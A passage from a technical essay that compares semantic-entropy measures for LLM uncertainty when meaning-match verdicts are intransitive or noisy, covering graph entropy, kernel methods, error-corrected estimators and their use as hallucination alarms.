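where τ is a scale that the user chooses. Setting $z_{ij}=\exp((s_{ij}-1)/\tau)$ turns this into Leinster and Cobbold's measure minus a constant, ln *n* + 1/τ. For ten answers and τ = 1, the constant is 3.30, so the raw scores are negative. If matches score 1 and mismatches 0, the launch sample gets −3.08, or 0.22 once the constant is added back. This is below 0.386 because at τ = 1 even completely different answers have a similarity *z* of 0.37. As τ approaches 0, that similarity vanishes and the value approaches 0.386.

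Nguyen and colleagues prove that their measure equals discrete semantic entropy if the similarity is τ ln(1/*n*) within each group and minus infinity between groups. In their experiments, however, they use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot be minus infinity. The theorem therefore does not show that the score they tested equals discrete semantic entropy when matching is transitive.

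### Symbols that cannot all be told apart

János Körner met the same difficulty in a 1973 paper on coding for an "ambiguous alphabet". Simonyi explains in *Perfect graphs and graph entropy* that Körner considered a source that emits symbols at random and a receiver that can tell only some pairs of symbols apart. The theory doesn't assume that being indistinguishable is transitive.

Suppose someone wants to transmit a long series of answers, each a launch date, in as few bits as possible. Two series must have different codewords if their answers are distinguishable in at least one position, but otherwise they may share one. The code may fail on a small fraction of series. Körner's graph entropy is the lowest average number of bits per answer that such codes can approach as the series gets longer.

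It has a formula that requires no long series. List every set of answers in which all pairs match. These sets may overlap, which is the difference from a partition. Give each set a nonnegative weight so that the weights add up to 1, and let $a_i$ be the total weight of the sets that contain answer *i*. Then

$$H_G=\min\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln a_i\Big)$$

where the minimum is over all choices of weights.

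In the launch sample, only {A, B} and {B, C} matter, because moving weight from a smaller set to a larger one that contains it never raises the sum. Let {A, B} have weight *w* and {B, C} have weight 1 − *w*. Since B belongs to both sets, $a_B=1$, and the quantity to minimize is

$$-0.5\ln w-0.2\ln 1-0.3\ln(1-w)$$

The derivative is zero when 0.5/*w* = 0.3/(1 − *w*), so *w* = 5/8. The entropy is 0.5 ln(8/5) + 0.3 ln(8/3) = 0.529.

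Harangi, in *Introduction to Graph Entropy*, gives a quick test of whether such a solution is the best one. The sum of $p_i/a_i$ must be at most 1 for every set of mutually matching answers. The sum is 0.5/0.625 + 0.2/1 = 1 for {A, B} and 0.2/1 + 0.3/0.375 = 1 for {B, C}. Larger samples need a computer, and Harangi describes a simple iterative algorithm that always converges to the minimum.

An entropy of 0.529 nats is 0.76 bits per answer. Transmitting all three answers exactly would take 1.49 bits, and always grouping "1998" with October would take 0.88. The optimal code needs fewer bits because it can treat each "1998" as October or March, whichever saves space in that series. This helps only when many answers are sent at once. *Source coding and graph entropies* (1996) relates the number of bits needed to send one instance to chromatic entropy, and the number needed to send many to Körner's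 entropy. Chromatic entropy is the lowest entropy of any partition whose groups contain only matching answers, which here is 0.611 nats, or 0.88 bits.

When matching is transitive, every set of mutually matching answers lies inside one class, so the sum can be minimized by giving weight only to whole classes. The sum is then −Σ*p*(*c*) ln *w*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of class *c* and *w*(*c*) is its weight. It is smallest when *w*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) for every class, and this minimum is semantic entropy.

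With yes-or-no verdicts, these values always come in the same order: Rao's measure is the lowest, followed by Leinster and Cobbold's, Körner's, and the entropy of any partition that groups only matching answers. Rao's is lowest because 1 − *y* never exceeds −ln *y*. Körner's can't exceed the entropy of such a partition, because giving each group its own probability as a weight is one of the choices in the minimum. For the middle step, let $q_i$ be the chance that a random answer matches answer *i*. For any choice of weights,

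$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{a_i}{q_i}\;\le\;\ln\sum_i\frac{p_i\,a_i}{q_i}\;\le\;0$$

The left side is Leinster and Cobbold's measure minus the quantity that Körner minimizes. The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, and the second because $q_i$ is at least the probability of any set of matching answers that contains $i$.

### Why a table of matches needs repair

Another approach uses the eigenvalues of the similarity table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If the eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1, they behave like probabilities, and one can calculate their entropy:

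$$\mathrm{VNE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

This is von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems. It works on a table of 0s and 1s only if the verdicts are transitive.

Suppose first that sameness of meaning is transitive. With the answers sorted by class, the table has blocks of 1s along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A block of *m* answers has one eigenvalue equal to *m*, and the rest are 0. Dividing the table by the number of answers makes each nonzero eigenvalue equal to the share of answers in one class, so the von Neumann entropy of the divided table equals discrete semantic entropy.

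If the verdicts aren't transitive, the table contains an intransitive triple:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Consider three answers where A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. Their table of matches, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, has eigenvalues of about 2.41, 1 and −0.41. The full table then has a negative eigenvalue too. If we give A, B and C the weights 1, −1 and 1, give every other answer the weight 0, and multiply each entry in the full table by the weights of its row and column, the entries add up to 3 − 4 = −1. A symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues can't give a negative total. So a table of yes-or-no matches has no negative eigenvalues exactly when matching is transitive.

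Von Neumann entropy treats eigenvalues as probabilities and takes their logarithms, so it requires a kernel, which here means a symmetric table of similarities with no negative eigenvalues. The judge's verdicts must be converted into a kernel before the entropy can be computed.

### Spreading heat over the answers

In 2024, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, proposed doing this with a graph. Their preferred version works as follows:

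1. Label every pair of answers in both directions with an NLI model. Score each direction 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two scores to get the weight *W* of the link between the answers.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each answer's links.
3. Compute the heat kernel $K=e^{-tL}$. Its entries show how much heat would reach each answer after time *t* if the heat started at another answer and spread along the links.
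4. Rescale *K* so that every diagonal entry is 1/*n*, and take the von Neumann entropy.

In the launch sample, identical answers are linked with weight 2. A full date and "1998" get 1.5, because the date entails the year and the year is neutral toward the date. The two full dates get 0. With the default setting *t* = 0.3, the formulas give 1.12 for this sample.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that their approach generalizes semantic entropy: for any grouping of the answers, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy. The proof builds a block for each group, with every entry equal to the group's probability divided by its number of answers. Each block has one nonzero eigenvalue, the group's probability. This kernel requires a grouping to start from, so the theorem doesn't explain what to do with intransitive verdicts. It also doesn't apply to the heat kernel at *t* =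 0.3, which misses semantic entropy even when the verdicts are perfectly transitive:

| Ten answers | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.3 | *t* = 1 | *t* very large | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entail one another | 2.30 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch sample | 2.30 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 0 | depends on order |
| Five each of two conflicting dates | 2.30 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

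At *t* = 0, no heat has moved and every answer counts as a separate meaning. At very large *t*, heat has spread evenly within each group of answers connected by a chain of links, and the measure becomes the entropy of the connected components. The sorites problem then returns, and the measure falls to 0 for the launch sample. The useful values of *t* lie between these extremes, but nothing about meaning determines which one to choose.

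The right *t* also depends on the number of answers, because more answers mean more links for heat to flow through. With a hundred answers in the same proportions as the launch sample, *t* = 0.3 gives an entropy of about 0.001 instead of 1.12. Nikitin and colleagues plot the entropy for graphs of 10 to 50 answers and recommend avoiding values of *t* at which it collapses. They also allow a normalized Laplacian, which largely removes the effect of size. But at *t* = 0.3, that version gives ten answers that all entail one another an entropy of 2.297, close to the maximum of 2.303.

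### When one answer is vaguer than another

The measures of Rao, Leinster and Cobbold, and Körner all count "1998" as agreeing with both dates, so a model would look more certain if it replaced most of its full dates with "1998". If it gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, graph entropy would fall from 0.529 to 0.265, even though the model would be just as uncertain whether the month was October or March.

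Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, instead treat a vague answer as partial ignorance. They merge answers that entail each other but keep a record of one-way entailments. They then list mutually exclusive possibilities, so that a vague answer covers several of them. They assign each answer's probability to the set of possibilities it covers, and the total probability of unsampled answers to the whole list. Finally, they divide each set's probability equally among its members and take the entropy of the result.

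In their example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. The answer "Queen elizabeth" covers both Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth, so its probability of 0.1 is split between them. When the unsampled answers have a total probability of 0.2, the measure is 1.27 nats. If that total increases to 0.6 and the sampled answers keep the same relative probabilities, the measure rises to 1.52 nats. Semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both cases because it rescales the sampled answers' probabilities to add up to 1.

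For the launch dates, the possibilities are 1 October 1998, 12 March 1998 and any other day in 1998. If we use the sample shares as probabilities and assume that nothing is missing, the 0.2 for "1998" divides equally among these three and the entropy is 0.870. This is higher than the 0.662 for the eight full dates alone, which seems right if "1998" means that the model doesn't know the day.

But the value depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If each day of 1998 were a separate possibility, the same answers would give 2.20. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues choose the coarsest list that can represent the observed answers, which is a sensible convention but not a fact about the model. The list can even determine the whole score. For a question about which mountain's peak is farthest from the Earth's center, the unsampled answers had a probability of 0.998, and the score was 1.79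 nats, which is ln 6, the value for six equally likely possibilities regardless of what the sampled answers were.

Long answers routinely cause this problem because each has a tiny probability, so Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues recommend the method only for short ones. The method also needs token probabilities, and it still does some grouping because it merges answers that entail each other. That step has to resolve inconsistent verdicts, which they attribute to ambiguity and the judge's errors.

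They also counted those inconsistencies, which the early papers on semantic entropy did not. On TriviaQA, with five short answers per question and strict two-way entailment, they compared the ordinary greedy groups with the judge's verdicts on all pairs. For Llama-2-7B, an average of 0.006 pairs per question shared a group without entailing each other, and 0.024 pairs entailed each other but were in different groups. For Falcon-40B, the averages were 0.012 and 0.028. So the groups and the verdicts disagreed on at most 3% of questions for Llama-2-7B and 4% for Falcon-40B. Intransitivity is rare in this setting, so better error detection there must come mainly from something else, such as allowing for unsampled answers.

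### How well the scores detect errors

Nikitin and colleagues compared their method with semantic entropy on 12 models and five question sets. With the heat kernel, their method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations, and than discrete semantic entropy in 77%. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

The experiments used full-sentence answers, which vary more in detail. In one case, a model was asked several times about the origin of uniformitarianism, a principle in geology, and named James Hutton each time. Some answers added Hutton's nationality or profession, or explained the principle. Only two answers were equivalent under strict entailment, so semantic entropy was high even though the model was consistent and right. The kernel treated two answers as partly similar when only one entailed the other.

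That advantage disappears with short answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to answer "as briefly as possible" and found that the heat kernel did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of them. Their own measure averaged 0.80 to 0.84 across five question sets, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for discrete semantic entropy.

This gain probably doesn't come from a better account of meaning, because the similarities were based on word overlap. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.89, while "Paris" and "the French capital" have 0. For question answering, Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap to decide which answers were correct, which favored scores that track wording. This advantage can't fully explain the gain, since word overlap also worked best on summaries when they were graded with a separate measure based on embeddings.

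The formula seems to matter little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC stayed between 0.830 and 0.832 as τ varied from 0.1 to 100. When τ is very large, the measure ranks questions almost exactly as average pairwise similarity (1 minus Rao's measure) does. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.79 for a baseline they describe as average word overlap. The two AUROCs should be nearly equal if both use the same overlaps, so the baseline probably differs in some detail of its calculation.

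Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, provide a cleaner comparison because every method uses the same answers and similarities. Their own method combines embedding and entailment scores into a graph, then uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each answer partial membership in several communities. It averages the answers' embeddings within each community, builds a kernel from the averages, and computes the Rényi entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues. The entropy's order, α, controls how much the largest eigenvalues count, and α = 1 gives von Neumann entropy.

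The table shows AUROCs averaged over four question sets. The column for average dissimilarity is Rao's measure, which appears in this literature as "Deg".

| Model | Semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Average dissimilarity | Soft communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
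| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

Average dissimilarity, the simplest measure, scores only 0.004 to 0.006 below the most complicated one and beats semantic entropy on every model. The gap depends on α, for which Li and Du tried six values on Llama-3.2-1B. They used the best, α = 2, in their main experiments, which include the same model and questions. At α = 1.01, their method scored 0.796, which is lower than the score for average dissimilarity.

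Their published algorithm also has no rule for choosing the signs of eigenvectors, which undermines the claim that it is more stable than greedy grouping. If a vector is an eigenvector, so is its negative, and a program may return either. The algorithm calculates memberships by comparing an answer's entries in different eigenvectors, so reversing the sign of one eigenvector changes them. For example, suppose there are two communities, the sharpness setting is 1, and an answer has entries 0.4 and 0.3. Its membership in the first community is 0.52. Reversing the second eigenvector changes the entries to 0.4 and −0.3, and the membership to 0.67. The same set of answers can therefore have several scores, as with greedy grouping.

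### Has the arbitrary choice only moved?

A critic could say that these methods hide the problem instead of solving it. Greedy grouping depends on an arbitrary order and correlation clustering breaks ties arbitrarily, but a kernel has an arbitrary scale, and the soft-community method has settings for the scale, the order α, the number of communities and the mix of similarity scores. Error detection can't show which settings are correct. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers test a score against something that does, usually correctness.

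This objection is strong against the kernel methods and weaker against the simpler measures. With yes-or-no verdicts, Rao's, Leinster and Cobbold's, and Körner's measures have no settings. They give different values for the launch sample because they measure different things, as the mean and the median do. With graded scores, the choice of similarity function is a difficulty, since a score of 0.8 from one encoder may correspond to 0.5 from another. Partitioning the answers requires that choice too, as well as a cutoff.

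The critic can also object, correctly, that whenever the verdicts are intransitive, the results are no longer entropies of a distribution over meanings. For the launch sample at *t* = 0.3, the heat kernel's eigenvalues include 0.67, which belongs to a pattern that spans all ten answers, and 0.20, which belongs to a contrast between the two dates. Neither is the probability of October or of any other meaning. Nikitin and colleagues describe each answer as a mixture of "pure semantic meanings", by analogy with quantum states, but their method doesn't identify those meanings.

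The simpler measures don't need such an analogy. Rao's is the probability that two answers don't match, and Körner's is the minimum number of bits per answer that a specific coding task requires. The model and the judge determine both values, whether or not the answers have separate meanings. Both measures also converge as the sample grows, provided the judge's verdict on a pair doesn't depend on the other answers. In the launch example, the sample value of Rao's measure converges to 0.30, whereas the greedy score doesn't converge.

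Small changes in similarity also have only small effects on these measures. In the earlier triple with scores of 0.9 for A–B and 0.8 for B–C, raising the A–C score from 0.15 to 0.25 made the entropy of the best partition drop from 0.637 to 0. The same change lowers Leinster and Cobbold's measure only from 0.306 to 0.273, and Rao's from 0.256 to 0.233. This gradual change suits a degree theory of vagueness.

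The smoothness depends on graded scores. The preferred version of kernel language entropy uses only the NLI model's most probable label, so a link's weight jumps by 0.5 when a tiny change in probability switches that label from "neutral" to "entailment". Even with yes-or-no verdicts, a single mistake need not change the result much. In the earlier case of ten answers with two meanings, one wrong match reduced the entropy of the connected components from 0.693 to 0. With the same mistake, Leinster and Cobbold's measure falls only to 0.657 and Rao's falls from 0.50 to 0.48, while Körner's stays at 0.693.

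## Estimating the entropy when the judge makes mistakes

Rao's and Körner's measures accept the judge's verdicts as given. Other methods assume that some verdicts are mistakes and estimate the entropy that a perfect judge would have found. They assume that sameness of meaning is in fact transitive, so an intransitive triple must come from a measurement error, as when the measured angles of a triangle add up to 181 degrees.

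### One hidden meaning per answer

These methods share a simple model in which every answer has exactly one hidden meaning, which the language model draws at random with probabilities θ₁ to θ_K. For each pair of answers, the judge returns "same" with probability *q* if the meanings differ and *q* + Δ if they are equal. The judge's errors on different pairs are independent. The methods estimate the entropy of the hidden meanings, −Σθ ln θ.

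The judge in the earlier example, which got 7.3% of pairs wrong in each direction, has *q* = 0.073 and Δ = 0.854. If Δ were 0, its verdicts would carry no information about meaning.

Like epistemicism, the model assumes one true partition. It also assumes that enough noisy verdicts will reveal the entropy of that partition, whereas epistemicists think we cannot know where a vague boundary lies.

### Recovering the groups

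Liu finds the hidden groups by spectral clustering:

1. Judge every pair and record the verdicts in a table, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different".
2. Compute the graph Laplacian *L* of this table, as for the heat kernel.
3. Take the first *K* eigenvectors of *L*. They give each answer *K* coordinates, and answers that share many matches get similar ones.
4. Sort the answers into *K* groups by their coordinates, and compute the entropy from the group sizes.

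An answer's coordinates depend on all the verdicts, so a single mistake changes them only slightly. In the earlier case of ten answers with two meanings and one wrong match, the second eigenvector is positive on one group of five and negative on the other, so the method returns the right groups, as correlation clustering does.

Liu proves that the estimate converges to the true entropy as the number of answers *n* grows. The proof assumes that the number of meanings is known, that no group's share of the answers becomes too small, and that the two match rates stay fixed and different from each other. The error from misplacing answers shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, while the error from sampling shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*n*, because the judge compares each new answer with every earlier one, but each new answer adds only one draw from the model.

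The theorem describes a limit. When there are two or more groups, one of its technical conditions, taken from an earlier proof about spectral clustering, can't hold with fewer than about 10¹⁸ answers. Liu's simulations are a better guide to real samples. They use sentences that list the hobbies of a man named John, and two sentences have the same meaning if they list the same hobbies in any order. The table shows the average error in the entropy for 50 sentences.

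| Judge | Equal pairs matched | Different pairs matched | Error, two equal groups | Error, groups of 20%, 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 7% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 96% | 15% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5 | 67% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Command R | 61% | 5% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-3B | 99% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Command R missed 39% of the true matches but still gave almost the right entropy. Of the two judges that failed, one matched nearly everything and the other matched almost nothing. The error was usually small when Δ was above 0.4 and usually large below it, a jump that Liu's theory doesn't predict.

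Knowing *K* in advance is a big advantage, because someone trying to catch errors mainly needs to find out whether *K* is 1. If ten answers all mean the same and the user sets *K* = 2, the method still splits them into two groups and reports uncertainty where there is none. Liu points to a way of estimating *K* by cross-validation, which checks how well each candidate value predicts verdicts left out of the fit.

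### Estimating the entropy without the groups

Entropy depends only on how common each meaning is, so it should be possible to estimate it without assigning each answer to a meaning. Yu and Liu (2026) do this in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, using how often small patterns occur in the judge's verdicts.

They first correct each verdict for the judge's known error rates. If *A* is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", the corrected verdict is

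$$X=\frac{A-q}{\Delta}$$

It averages 1 for pairs with the same meaning and 0 for pairs with different meanings, so its average over all pairs estimates *P*₂ = Σθ², the chance that two random answers share a meaning.

Suppose the judge with *q* = 0.073 and Δ = 0.854 matches 77.3% of all pairs. Then *P*₂ is (0.773 − 0.073)/0.854 = 0.82. If there are only two meanings, their probabilities must be 0.9 and 0.1, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The entropy is then 0.33, calculated without assigning any answer to a group.

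With three meanings, the method also needs *P*₃, the chance that three random answers all share a meaning. To estimate it, Yu and Liu take three answers A, B and C, multiply the corrected verdicts on A–B and B–C, and average such products over every way of linking three answers by two verdicts. For meanings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *P*₂ is 0.38 and *P*₃ is 0.16, and no other three probabilities give both values. In general, *K* meanings require groups of up to *K* answers. If noise produces estimates that no set of probabilities could give, the method moves them to the nearest possible values.

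An intransitive triple needs no special treatment here. With this judge, it contributes 0.33 to the average for *P*₃, a little over a quarter of the 1.18 that three matching answers contribute.

The method needs *q*, Δ and an upper limit on *K*. Yu and Liu note that the error rates can be estimated from pairs with known meanings, but the rates must be accurate if the judge is weak. With Δ = 0.1, a mistake of 0.01 in *q* shifts the estimate of *P*₂ by 0.1.

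### How weak a judge can be

A weak judge can still be useful if there are enough answers, because the number of patterns grows much faster than the number of answers. A pattern of *K* answers multiplies *K* − 1 corrected verdicts, and dividing by Δ magnifies the noise in each. The variance of one product is therefore of order 1/Δ^(2*K*−2). Averaging over about *n*^*K* patterns reduces it to the order of

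$$\frac{1}{n^K\Delta^{2K-2}}$$

For three meanings, this shrinks to zero if *n*³Δ⁴ grows without bound. Suppose Δ shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −β, so a larger β means the judge weakens faster. The error then vanishes for β below 3/4. Yu and Liu prove that when β is 3/4 or above, every estimator fails for some set of meaning probabilities. This limit on β falls to 2/3 for four meanings and 5/8 for five, and approaches 1/2 as *K* grows.

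When β is above 1/2, the verdicts give almost no information about the meaning of any single answer. With three meanings, no method of guessing an answer's meaning does noticeably better than always guessing the most common one. So when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, the entropy of the groups can still be estimated even though the groups themselves can't be recovered.

The entropy estimate converges more slowly when some meanings are rare. Entropy changes very quickly as a probability moves away from zero, so a small error in a rare meaning's probability becomes a larger error in the entropy. If none of the three meanings is rare, the squared error shrinks as 1/*N*, where *N* = *n*³Δ⁴. If two may be rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/√*N*.

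A judge may also recognize some meanings more reliably than others, perhaps because the answers expressing them are shorter. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* shows that this makes estimation harder even if the user knows exactly how the judge's sensitivity varies. With three meanings and almost any unequal sensitivities, the limit on β falls from 3/4 to 5/8.

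The paper's main example is a judge that matches equal pairs with probability *q* + Δ for the first meaning, *q* + 2Δ for the second and *q* + 4Δ for the third. It recognizes every meaning at least as well as a judge that uses *q* + Δ for all three. But consider two language models:

| | First meaning | Second meaning | Third meaning | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
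| Model 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

This judge matches pairs equally often for both models. Model 1 repeats itself more in its second meaning and model 2 in its third, and the unequal sensitivities cancel the difference. The loop-free patterns of three and four answers also have the same averages for both models, so the smallest loop-free patterns that distinguish them contain five answers. Their averages become reliable only if *n*⁵Δ⁸ grows without limit, which requires β below 5/8. Knowing the sensitivities doesn't help enough, because nobody knows which meaning a particular matched pair has.

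The rate of false matches can also vary between pairs of meanings, since a judge is more likely to confuse meanings that are close. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) find that the limit for three meanings is then 2/3 for some judges and 5/8 for others, again assuming all the error rates are known.

These limits concern very large samples and very weak judges. With 10,000 answers, *n* to the power −5/8 is about 0.003 and *n* to the power −3/4 is 0.001, so the dispute is over judges that return "same" perhaps 50.3% or 50.1% of the time for equal meanings and 50% for different ones. Four of the judges in Liu's simulations had a Δ between 0.55 and 0.81. For someone with ten answers and a judge like those, the theorems show that uneven errors matter but not how much, because the papers don't work out the constants.

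### Meanings that never appear in the sample

An entropy estimate from ten answers can be wrong even if every verdict is right. A meaning with probability 0.05 is absent from 60% of samples of ten, and an absent meaning adds nothing to the score. For a model equally likely to express each of ten meanings, the true entropy is 2.30, but discrete semantic entropy averages 1.77 over samples of ten.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* borrows a correction from ecology, where people estimate how many species a survey has missed. The clue is the number of meanings that appear exactly once, *f*₁. If many do, there are probably others that appear zero times. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the total probability of the meanings already seen, is

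$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share *p* by this coverage, to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning that common would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H=-\sum_c\frac{\hat C p_c\ln(\hat C p_c)}{1-(1-\hat C p_c)^n}$$

For ten answers in groups of five, three, one and one, the coverage is 0.8 and the entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45.

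The formula fails if all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then 0. The paper's hybrid version therefore adds a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the eigenvalues of a table of entailment scores without grouping the answers. The hybrid version uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the second if all the answers differ, and replaces the coverage with the number of meanings seen divided by the estimated total. This ratio differs from the coverage unless all meanings are equally likely. If one meaning has probability 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, a sample containing only the common one covers 91% of the probability but a tenth of the meanings.

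Even so, the hybrid came closest to the reference value, the semantic entropy of 100 samples, for all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Each estimate used ten samples. The largest improvement was for Mistral-7B on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, where the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 1.31 with Chao–Shen and to 0.73 with the hybrid. The hybrid reduced the typical error from about 1.4 nats to 0.85, which is still large.

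The correction also helped detect wrong answers. Among eleven measures, the hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while ordinary semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings shared the top places with the heat kernel and the eigenvalue count.

The hybrid estimate can be too high if a rare meaning turns up early. Suppose a model gives one meaning 99% of the time and another 1%, for an entropy of 0.06. A sample with nine of the first and one of the second gives 0.33, and the Chao–Shen correction raises that to 0.53. The paper reports three questions where this made the hybrid estimate at least ten times too high.

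A judge's mistake has the same effect. If ten answers all mean the same and the judge wrongly splits one off, the correction counts that answer as evidence of unseen meanings and again raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53, when it should be 0. Wrong splits and missed meanings can partly cancel in the uncorrected score, so correcting only for missed meanings can increase the total error.

### Noise or vagueness?

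All the corrections for a judge's mistakes depend on each answer having one hidden meaning. This fails in the launch-date sample, where "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "12 March 1998" under the relaxed rule, even though the judge makes no errors. If these three answers have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in a large sample, the pattern method gives *P*₂ = 0.70 and *P*₃ = 0.52. For any real partition, the chance that three random answers have three different meanings is 1 − 3*P*₂ + 2*P*₃, but here the formula gives −0.06, which is impossible for a probability.

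Yu and Liu's estimator would treat the negative value as noise, replace the estimates with the nearest possible values and return an entropy of 0.49. That is the entropy of two meanings with probabilities 0.81 and 0.19, which match no grouping of the three answers. Anyone using the method should look at the estimates before that adjustment, because a clearly negative value in a large sample is evidence against the model, although a positive one isn't evidence for it.

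Repeated judging offers a more general test. Majority votes remove random errors, but if two answers really are a borderline case of sameness, competent judges should keep dividing over them. The table gives the chance that the majority verdicts on A, B and C are intransitive in three situations:

| Judges | Equal meanings, independent 7.3% errors | A–B and B–C divide judges evenly, A–C clearly differ | Equal meanings, but each judge splits A–C 90% of the time |
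|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 97% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% | 99% |
| 9 | 0.06% | 25% | 99.9% |

Noise disappears in the first case, and a lasting even split in the second suggests vagueness. The last column is the difficult case because, if judges share a bias, adding more of them makes the mistake look more certain. Intransitivity that comes from the rule, as with "1998", would look the same as a shared bias.

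Shared bias is likely, because many judges learned from the same datasets. If five NLI classifiers all penalize extra detail, their agreement isn't five independent pieces of evidence. If half the judges learned to ignore extra detail and half learned to penalize it, their disagreement can look like vagueness. Bias can also hide vagueness, since judges that all learned the same arbitrary cutoff would agree on whether "about 60 minutes" and "about 70 minutes" mean the same thing, even if the meaning of the words doesn't determine the answer. Asking people instead avoids the common training data, and the lasting disagreements that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found are the kind that vagueness would produce.

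Another kind of evidence could come from asking many judges whether "about 61 minutes", "about 62 minutes" and so on mean the same as "about 60 minutes". In the simplest hidden-meaning model, the share answering "same" falls from *q* + Δ to *q* in a single step. If sameness of meaning is vague, the share should fall gradually. But an epistemicist would also predict a gradual fall, since judges should be least reliable near a boundary they can't locate.

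The hidden-meaning model can fit every possible table of match rates if every distinct answer has its own meaning and the rate of false matches depends on the pair, as Liu and colleagues assume for three meanings. Its entropy is then the entropy over strings. The model is testable only if the number of meanings is small. Two answers with the same meaning must then have the same match rate with every third answer, which is Goodman's criterion for identical colors applied to rates instead of single verdicts.

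The best control for shared bias is material with a definite meaning, such as computer programs or Liu's lists of hobbies. If an intransitive triple in such material persists across many judges, it must come from bias. However, a bias measured on programs may not carry over to durations, and we can't check for it on borderline durations because they have no correct answers to compare against.

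## Using semantic uncertainty to trigger an alarm

A meaning-level monitor compares the meanings of a model's outputs and raises an alarm when they vary too much. With semantic entropy, the alarm is triggered when the score exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.65 nats. Farquhar and colleagues suggest responding to the alarm by refusing to answer, warning the user or searching for supporting documents. Liang and colleagues also list asking the user to clarify the question and rechecking the model's reasoning. In a hospital or a law firm, the system could pass the case to a person.

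An error in the score affects an alarm only if it moves the score across the alarm's threshold. If different groupings of the same answers give entropies from 1.0 to 1.6, an alarm set at 0.65 sounds for all of them. But two groupings of the launch dates give 0.611 and 0.693, so whether the same alarm sounds depends on which grouping is used.

### Proposed and actual uses

Question answering is the best-tested use. Farquhar and colleagues measured how accurate a model is on the remaining questions when it declines those with the highest entropy. On the biography claims, this worked better than their baselines until the system had declined 20% of the cases. After that, showing the model its alternative answers and asking whether the original was true worked slightly better. The University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*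 described legal and medical question answering as future uses, and said the method can take several times as much computation as ordinary generation.

LLMs often make errors in clinical text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 emergency visits in which only 33% of GPT-4's discharge summaries were free of errors and 42% contained invented information. It also cites a study in which GPT-4's output varied when researchers repeated the same question about drug interactions. These results show a need for an alarm, but they aren't evidence that semantic entropy would work as one.

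Bouchard and colleagues at CVS Health have in mind coding agents and database tools that run generated code with little or no human review. They released their methods in UQLM, an open-source library. It converts entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. With one original answer and ten samples, an entropy of 0.65 becomes a confidence of 0.73, but with five samples the same entropy becomes 0.64. Anyone who sets the alarm threshold by confidence has to adjust it when the number of samples changes.

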